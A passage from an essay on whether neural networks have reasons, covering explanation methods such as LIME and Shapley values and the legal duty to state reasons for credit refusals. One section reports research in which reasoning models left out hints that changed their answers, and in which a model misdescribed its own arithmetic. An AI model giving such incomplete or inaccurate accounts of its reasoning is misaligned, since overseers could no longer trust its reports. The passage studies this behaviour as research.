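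They offer LIME as a starting point. They write that its explanations are not yet reason explanations, but that someone can extract a reason from what LIME highlights. If it highlights a giraffe's neck, the reason for the answer "giraffe" is that the image shows an animal with a long neck. If it highlights snow behind a husky, the reason for the answer "wolf" is that the image shows snow, and the classifier is at fault.

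However, the person who extracts the reason has to supply part of it, because a patch of snow is also a patch of white and a patch without grass. A researcher could find out which of these matters by testing the classifier on huskies in front of a white wall or on pale sand.

The loan network has the same problem that Baum and colleagues find in the explanation about the bribe. LIME would give the applicant's transfers a negative score. This could mean that transfers are a reason against lending, or that they are what Baum and colleagues call an attenuator, which weakens another reason. An inflow of 5 is a good sign, but less so if 3 of it came from the applicant's other accounts. The attenuator interpretation makes much more sense, since transfers have no relation to repayment. But nobody can learn this from the score, or even from the complete formula, inflow − transfers, without knowing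 how the two features are related among customers.

### Graff's two objections

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), the philosopher Joris Graff rejects both proposals. He divides theories of motivating reasons into two families and argues that neither fits the methods used to explain networks.

The first family, which includes Davidson's theory, identifies reasons with causes or dispositions. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in a network could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a decision. In the wolf classifier, activations that respond to snow raise the output for "wolf", but Davidson's theory also requires a favourable attitude towards some property of the action. During training, the computer used an error formula to favour correct answers, but the finished classifier contains only the resulting weights and has no obvious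 state that stands for wanting to be right.

Baum and colleagues avoid this objection by not requiring such an attitude. But their functional definition must then distinguish reasons from mere causes in some other way. For example, a speck of dust on a camera might also change the classifier's answer, but nobody would call the dust the classifier's reason for giving it.

Dretske's theory suggests a way to make the distinction. The activations for snow came to raise the output because snow and the label "wolf" occurred together in the training photographs. What the activations indicate therefore helps explain their effect, which isn't true of the dust. This makes the snow more like a reason but doesn't fully answer Graff, because it doesn't show that anything counts in favour of anything from the classifier's standpoint.

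In the second family of views, which includes Anscombe's, a reason explanation shows how the decision looked good to the decider. Graff argues that anyone who gives such an explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why something counted in favour of the decision. They must also assume that the decider has recognisable concerns and beliefs.

If asked why a foreign language matters, Herbert can say that the company has customers abroad, and then explain why he cares about serving them. LIME's explanation ends with the highlighted snow. A developer can add that all the wolves in the training photographs had snow behind them, but this is another cause of the answer "wolf" and doesn't show any reason the classifier had for giving it.

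Zerilli could reply, as Dennett would, that we may assume a network has concerns and beliefs whenever this makes prediction easier. The disagreement is then about how much the word "reason" implies. Graff thinks that causal explanations suit networks better and that talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also finds that explanations that give reasons are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. By contrast, Logins (2025) suggested in a talk at the Collège de France, *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, that explanation methods might improve if they moved from causes to reasons.

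Graff takes his argument further in his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, where he argues that AI systems, now and in the foreseeable future, have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", a term from Wittgenstein. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he thinks people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. This argument applies better to refusing a loan than to recognising a wolf, since a classifier can have evidence about what is in a photograph without belonging to a moral community.

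### What happens after someone gives a reason

Zerilli's comparison with people also faces an objection that *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) calls the equal opacity argument. According to this argument, people don't know the real causes of their decisions either, so it would be unfair to demand more from a network. The evidence includes a study in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for preferring a face they had not chosen.

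Peters doesn't dispute that people often make such mistakes, but he objects that the argument ignores what they do afterwards. When people give a reason, they often regulate their later thoughts and actions to fit it. Philosophers call this mindshaping. It makes people more predictable to others, even if the reason misdescribed what was in their minds before.

Suppose the loan officer Daniel refuses an applicant because he is in a bad mood, but says, and believes, that her income was too low. He may then apply that standard to the next 20 customers, so his explanation helps to predict those decisions even though it was wrong about the first. If LIME gives a wrong explanation of a network's first decision, the network's next 20 decisions will be the same as they would have been without the explanation. This gives us some basis for thinking, contrary to Zerilli, that people's reasons can be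 better guides to their behaviour.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Daniel could keep refusing women and approving men with the same income while sincerely citing income every time. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he allows that automated decisions may be more accurate or more trustworthy overall. He also compares one person with one AI system. A bank could check its network's decisions against the stated reason and retrain the network when they don't match, but then the people at the bank would be doing the regulating.

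### Justifying a decision without the network's reasons

Some uses of explanations don't require the network to have reasons of its own. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and Cohen respond to the criticism that methods like LIME only rationalise decisions after the fact. They argue that it is worth asking instead whether an algorithm is justifiable. They base this on the distinction between motivating reasons, which have to be the decider's own, and normative reasons, which don't.

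The bank can justify refusing the applicant by pointing out that her true income is 2, the loan requires 2.5, and the network's score equals true income for every customer. This justification doesn't depend on what the network believes or wants. The bank would also need data on whether people with incomes below 2.5 have trouble repaying, and it would need to defend the requirement.

This kind of justification doesn't show why the network refused the applicant. Daniel once refused her because of a missed payment in another customer's file, and her low income justified that refusal just as well. The bank has better evidence for the loan network's reason, because it can show that the score tracks income for all customers. If a network is right only most of the time, a good outcome in one case might be luck.

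Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty*, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that explanations can provide public reasons that justify the outputs of opaque systems used in science. He points out that scientists who work without AI also face uncertainty, because any conclusion drawn from a limited number of observations may be wrong. This is compatible with his earlier objection, because an explanation can give scientists grounds for accepting an output without making the network's future outputs conform to those grounds.

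### A reasons vector for every unit

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes a way to calculate reasons from activations. These are epistemic reasons, meaning reasons to believe something. For example, dark clouds are a reason to believe it will rain.

Their method starts with a set of cases, such as 1,024 images with their correct labels. The reasons vector r of a unit is the list of its activations in these cases. A proposition A, such as "the image shows a 3", corresponds to the set of cases in which it is true. Let b(w) be the probability of case w before we take the unit into account. The unit changes the probability of A to

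b*r(A) = Σ_{w in A} e^{r_w} b(w) / Σ_{all w} e^{r_w} b(w)

Here r_w is the unit's activation in case w, so cases in which the unit is more active become more probable. The strength with which the unit "speaks for" A compares the odds of A before and after this change:

D = ½ log [ (b*r(A) / b*r(not A)) / (b(A) / b(not A)) ]

A unit counts in favor of A if its value is positive and against A if its value is negative. To combine several units, one adds their vectors.

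Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a network that recognises more than 99% of handwritten digits. In the early layers, most units had low strengths for the proposition that the image shows a 3. Strengths were higher in later layers, and each output unit counted strongly in favour of its own digit and against the others.

They then intervened on a hidden layer. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is the unit's average activation. A unit with an average of 0.5 and an activation of −1 would go to 3.5. This changed the network's answer in 100% of cases for every digit except 1. Getting the network to answer with a particular digit was harder. For images of other digits, they took the 20 units that counted most strongly for the digit they wanted and replaced a with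 m − 5a. They report a success rate of about 60% for all digits except 3, 4 and 9, although later in the paper they say six digits were below 60%.

When the researchers also trained the network to increase the strengths of its output units, the success rates for the harder task rose to between 60% and 80%. When they added noise designed to cause mistakes, the network recognised 78.6% of digits, compared with 69.9% for a network with ordinary training.

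The method also worked on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model tested on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Changing the five units that counted most strongly for the model's answer and the five that counted most strongly against it reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones.

These are influence claims, supported by interventions. They show that the chosen units matter, although the interventions may push activations far outside their usual range. The strength D itself measures something closer to evidence. Suppose a bank has four equally probable customers, with incomes of 2 or 4 and transfers of 0 or 2 in every combination. Let A be the proposition that the customer can afford the loan, which is true for an income of 4. Treating each input and the score as a unit gives:

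| Unit | Values for customers with income 2 | Values for customers with income 4 | Strength for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 1 |
| Transfers | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| Score | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 1 |

Transfers get a strength of zero because they have no relation to income. But if a clerk changes transfers from 2 to 0 for the customer with an income of 2 and an inflow of 4, the score rises from 2 to 4 and the network approves the loan. D correctly shows that transfers are not evidence but, much like the activation pattern, does not show their influence on the score.

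The strength isn't a pure measure of evidence either, because inflow gets the same strength as the score, although an inflow of 4 leaves open whether the customer earns 2 or 4. The strength also depends on the scale of the activations. If the score comes from a hidden ReLU, rescaling that unit by a factor of 10 would raise its strength from 1 to 10 without changing any decision.

A unit's strength also depends on the choice of cases. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for images with snow and 0 for images without it. In a collection with two wolves in snow and two huskies on grass, its strength for "wolf" is 0.5. If one wolf and one husky are in snow and the others are on grass, its strength is 0. The classifier is the same for both collections, but the unit counts in favor of "wolf" only in the first.

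Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason as a kind of attitude towards a proposition. Their formula doesn't test whether a network has such an attitude, because it needs only a list of activations and a set of labelled cases. One could use it to calculate a strength for a barometer, with the barometer's readings as the vector and "it will rain" as the proposition. The result might show that the barometer is good evidence of rain, but nobody would conclude that the barometer had a reason to believe it would rain.

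### Reasons in a language model's own words

Unlike LIME or a barometer, a language model can state a reason in words and answer when someone asks why that reason counts. This meets part of Graff's second objection, but he also requires the answers to be accurate.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they corrected for switches that happened by chance.

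On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

This is stronger evidence than a mismatch between a stated reason and an attribution score, because the researchers changed only the hint and so knew what had changed the answer. The result resembles the stockings experiment, in which position influenced people's choices and nobody mentioned it. But a model can leave out a cause without giving a false reason. The considerations it wrote down may also have influenced its answer, and Anscombe could say that the hint was only a cause, not a reason. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may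 behave differently.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong as well as incomplete. The model worked out the last digit separately from the approximate size of the sum, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the model had probably learned the explanation from such texts, separately from learning to add.

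Language models also complicate Peters's contrast between people and AI systems. LIME's explanation of one decision doesn't affect the next one. But when a language model states a reason, its words become part of the input for the rest of the conversation and may make later answers more consistent with that reason. The effect normally ends with the conversation, because the conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

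A bank could test whether a model's stated reason helps to regulate its later decisions. Suppose the model refuses an applicant, writes that her income is below 2.5, and then judges 20 more customers in the same conversation. The bank could delete the sentence about income and have the model judge the same 20 customers again. If the new decisions fit the 2.5 standard less well, the stated reason had helped to regulate the original ones. The bank would still not know whether the model refused the first applicant because of her income.

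## Stating reasons to a person refused credit

A bank in the United States must state its reasons for refusing a loan, regardless of whether the neural network it used has reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, age and some other characteristics, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Under the U.S. Code, the lender's statement must contain the "specific reasons" for the refusal.

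### What the lender has to disclose

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which turns the Act into detailed rules. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days to answer a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach the qualifying score, so telling the applicant that she scored 2 and needed 2.5 would not be enough.

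The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address too briefly. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, though it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

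If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed in the applicant's record. The loan officer Daniel refused the applicant because of a missed payment in another customer's file. Her income was low enough to justify the refusal, but the bank would have broken this rule by giving it as the reason, because Daniel never looked at it.

Applicants disputed vague reasons for credit refusals long before lenders used neural networks. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.*, the lender told Fischl that his "credit references are insufficient". He argued that the actual reasons were his short credit history and the size of the loan compared with his existing debts. In 1983 the appeals court agreed that the stated reason did not meet the law's requirements.

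### Guidance that the CFPB has withdrawn

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency told lenders in Circular 2022-03 not to use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), it warned lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample notice when the listed reasons don't match the actual ones.

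The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, mainly because it no longer wanted to issue such guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the agency did not dispute the content of any of them. The circulars only stated the agency's policy and could not impose legal requirements, so the duties in the Act and Regulation B are still in force.

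The CFPB may have replaced Circular 2022-03. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026, with much the same message. His article, in a mortgage trade magazine, seems to be the only report of it, and the number could be a misprint for 2022-03. Either way, a lender has to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit.

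Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes the CFPB made to the regulation that took effect on July 21, 2026, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. The most important for scoring models is that the regulation no longer treats a neutral practice as discrimination because it harms one group more than another. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn the new rule, according to the NCLC.

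### From scores to reason codes

Lenders usually keep a list of standard phrases, called reason codes, and need a way to choose among them for each refusal. With a network, they can do this in four steps:

1. Choose an approved applicant, or a group of them, for comparison.
2. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the gap between the two scores.
3. Combine features that belong together, and rank those that counted against the refused applicant.
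4. Translate the top few into phrases.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe the first two steps as a team at the bank Wells Fargo developed them. They use Baseline Shapley, which compares the refused applicant D with a single approved applicant A. For a network f with two features, the contribution of the first is

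E₁ = ½ { [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)] }

This is the effect of changing the first feature from A's value to D's, averaged over the two possible values of the second. The bank only has to run the network four times to calculate this. Nair and colleagues add that LIME is unsuitable here if the two applicants are far apart, because a weighted sum that fits near one of them may not fit near the other.

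The Regulation B commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum. In the loan example, people who score exactly 2.5 have a true income of 2.5. Their transfers are unrelated to their income and average 1, so their average inflow is 3.5. The network gives these outputs:

| | Transfers of 3 (hers) | Transfers of 1 (theirs) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow of 5 (hers) | 2 | 4 |
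| Inflow of 3.5 (theirs) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Inflow contributes ½ × [(2 − 0.5) + (4 − 2.5)] = +1.5. Transfers contribute ½ × [(2 − 4) + (0.5 − 2.5)] = −2. The total is −0.5, which is how far she fell short.

The commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, and any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. Nair and colleagues discuss further choices. A common one is a reference applicant with the best or nearly the best values, although they consider the median more reasonable. Another is the closest set of values that would pass, which shows the applicant the smallest sufficient change. As with any attribution score, the result depends on the baseline:

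| Compared with | Inflow | Transfers | Inflow's contribution | Transfers' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant at the minimum score | 3.5 | 1 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Average of all applicants | 4 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| Closest passing values | 5.25 | 2.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Applicants at the minimum score with transfers like hers | 5.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

Transfers are the leading reason in the first two rows, transfers and inflow are tied in the third, and inflow leads in the last. The first two rows follow the methods in the commentary. A lender that used the method in the last row would have trouble arguing that its results were substantially similar to those of the commentary's methods.

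Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same kind of reversal in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the credit available on cards and similar accounts. The late payments were the leading reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Credit use became the leading reason, with the same record and the same model, when the comparison was with people who had narrowly passed despite similar payment histories and who used 27% of their available credit on average.

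The third step, combining features, can also change the ranking. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a customer's credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used as one block, because changing one of them alone would describe a customer who cannot exist. A lender that wants such a block must form it before calculating the scores. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have a high balance, a high percentage of credit used and a missed payment, and compares them with someone who has none of these. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If the lender then adds the first two values, credit use scores 2/3 and becomes the leading reason. If it treats the first two features as one from the start, credit use and the missed payment score 1/2 each.

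In the last step, a lender can still turn an accurate score into an inaccurate phrase. Regulation B does not let a lender tick the closest item on the sample checklist if that isn't the factor it used. For example, a lender that considers references only from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references". In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB applied this to algorithms. If a model refuses people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that profession affects future income. By that standard, if the French film fans on Twitter were a principal reason for Lucie's refusal, SmartCredit's bank would have to tell her that.

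### The applicant's notice

Under both comparisons in the commentary, the bank's notice to the refused applicant would give one reason, such as "too many transfers between your own accounts". The transfers did influence her score, but the reason is useless as advice because her score would stay at 2 if she stopped them.

Nor do transfers, taken alone, provide evidence about repayment. Once the bank knows her inflow, however, they do. Sudjianto and Burakov call this kind of information conditional weight of evidence. It is the change in the log odds of default when a lender learns one feature after already knowing the rest:

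W = log [ p / (1 − p) ] − log [ q / (1 − q) ]

Here p is the probability of default given the whole record, and q is the probability given everything except that feature. In the paper's example, learning about a customer's use of credit raises the probability from q = 10% to p = 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so W = log 2.25 = 0.81.

The refused applicant's inflow of 5 alone suggests an income of about 3.5, if income and transfers vary equally. Learning that her transfers are 3 lowers that estimate to 2, which makes repayment seem less likely. The phrase in the notice would mislead her, because it suggests that transfers are a bad sign in themselves.

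Sudjianto and Burakov say that conditional evidence is not a substitute for the reasons the law requires. If two features record the same missed payment, each adds nothing once the lender knows the other, so both have a conditional weight of zero. A lender that chose its reasons by conditional weight could leave the missed payment out of the notice even if it had caused the refusal. Conditional evidence is also hard to estimate, partly because lenders usually see repayment records only for customers they approved.

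The bank could write "money coming into your account, after subtracting transfers from your other accounts". This phrase names both scored factors and makes clear that moving more or less of her own money between accounts won't help. The bank might prefer to write "insufficient income", which is a good reason for refusal, and the network's score equals her income. But income is not one of the network's inputs, and the CFPB's example about professions suggests that a lender should name the factor it used, not what the factor is supposed to indicate.

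### Which of the four claims the law requires

Regulation B mainly requires an influence claim. A principal reason is a factor that pulled the applicant's score below a comparison group's, and changing that factor might not reverse the decision. If the lender who refuses anyone with a missed payment or an unpaid tax bill chose its reasons by Shapley values, its notice to an applicant with both problems would list both. But she wouldn't learn from the notice that she has to fix both to get credit.

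The notice does not have to include an evidence claim. Elsewhere, the Act requires a scoring system that uses an applicant's age to be "demonstrably and statistically sound". This requirement for evidence applies to the system as a whole, and a lender can meet it without telling any applicant how her age affected the result.

When a person decides, the rule comes close to requiring a motivating reason, since the factors Daniel reviewed are the ones he could have acted on. For a scoring system, the creditor has to state only factors that the system scored. The Act also entitles the applicant to reasons from the creditor, which is a person or a company. The bank therefore doesn't have to show that its network treated anything as counting in favour of refusal.

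The law doesn't require the stated factor to be a normative reason either. The ban on discrimination rules out some factors, but a lender can comply with the notice rule by accurately disclosing a bad reason. The CFPB noted in Circular 2023-03 that using such a factor might still be illegal on other grounds.

### European rights to an explanation

European law requires more information about how a system used the applicant's data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Taylor objects that this wording is too broad to be much use, since the fact that an opaque system made the decision is also meaningful information.

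The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the requirement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. SmartCredit's bank provided both when it showed Lucie the weights and let her follow the calculation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

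The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is an influence claim. The refused applicant had an inflow of 5 and transfers of 3. The bank could tell her that she would have passed with transfers of 2.5, or that she would have passed with an inflow of 5.5. Both statements are true, but she could easily misread the first as advice to move less money. The second correctly implies that she needs another 0.5 from outside her own accounts.

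Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so many loan applicants may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

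Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on them to determine which systems are high-risk. An applicant therefore can't assume from the original date alone that she can already use Article 86.

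### Do reasons given afterwards serve the law's purposes?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that computed explanations can do what the law expects of reasons. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law:

- It leads to better and more just decisions, because people who have to justify a decision take more care over it.
- It gives the affected person a fair chance to challenge the decision.
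- It respects both people as autonomous agents, the one who decides and the one who has to live with the result.
- It strengthens the decider's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they hear reasons.

They argue that most of this works by putting pressure on a human decider. Daniel might look at a file again if he knows he will have to defend his refusal, whereas the loan network outputs 2 whether or not anyone explains it later. They think explanations of AI decisions fail to serve the first three purposes and serve the fourth too well, because a convincing explanation can make people accept a decision they ought to contest. They also warn that companies or language models could use such explanations to manipulate people.

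The argument about care seems too strong for lending, because the duty to give reasons can still pressure the people who choose the model. Nair and colleagues, for instance, demonstrate their method on a network built so that its predicted risk can move in only one direction as certain features rise, a constraint they discuss as desirable in lending models. But this pressure affects the system's design and doesn't lead anyone to look again at a particular applicant's file.

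One reply to the point about challenging a decision is that even partial reasons are useful. Taylor, who is sceptical of a general right to explanation, grants that one explanation doesn't have to serve every purpose. A statement of the factors behind a credit decision may not give enough detail to judge whether the system harms society, but it can help the applicant decide what to do next. Even someone refused health insurance for a condition she can't change could use the reason to look for a different insurer.

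The notice about transfers could help in this way, despite its faults. Suppose another applicant has the same two numbers in her file, but the bank has wrongly counted 2 units of her salary as transfers from her own accounts. Her transfers should be 1, which would raise her score from 2 to 4 and get her the loan. If the notice names transfers, she knows which number to check. "Insufficient income" would be less help in finding the error, although it is the better justification for refusing the original applicant.

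In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB gave three purposes for such notices: correcting mistakes, helping people improve their credit, and helping to prevent and detect discrimination. The notice about transfers fails to help the applicant improve their credit, and no single notice can do much to prevent or detect discrimination. As Taylor points out, judging whether a system is fair requires information about how it applies its criteria to different people, such as whether it requires a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same loan. Taylor therefore recommends evaluating automated systems mainly by their outcomes, which a regulator could do with records that the refused applicant doesn't have.
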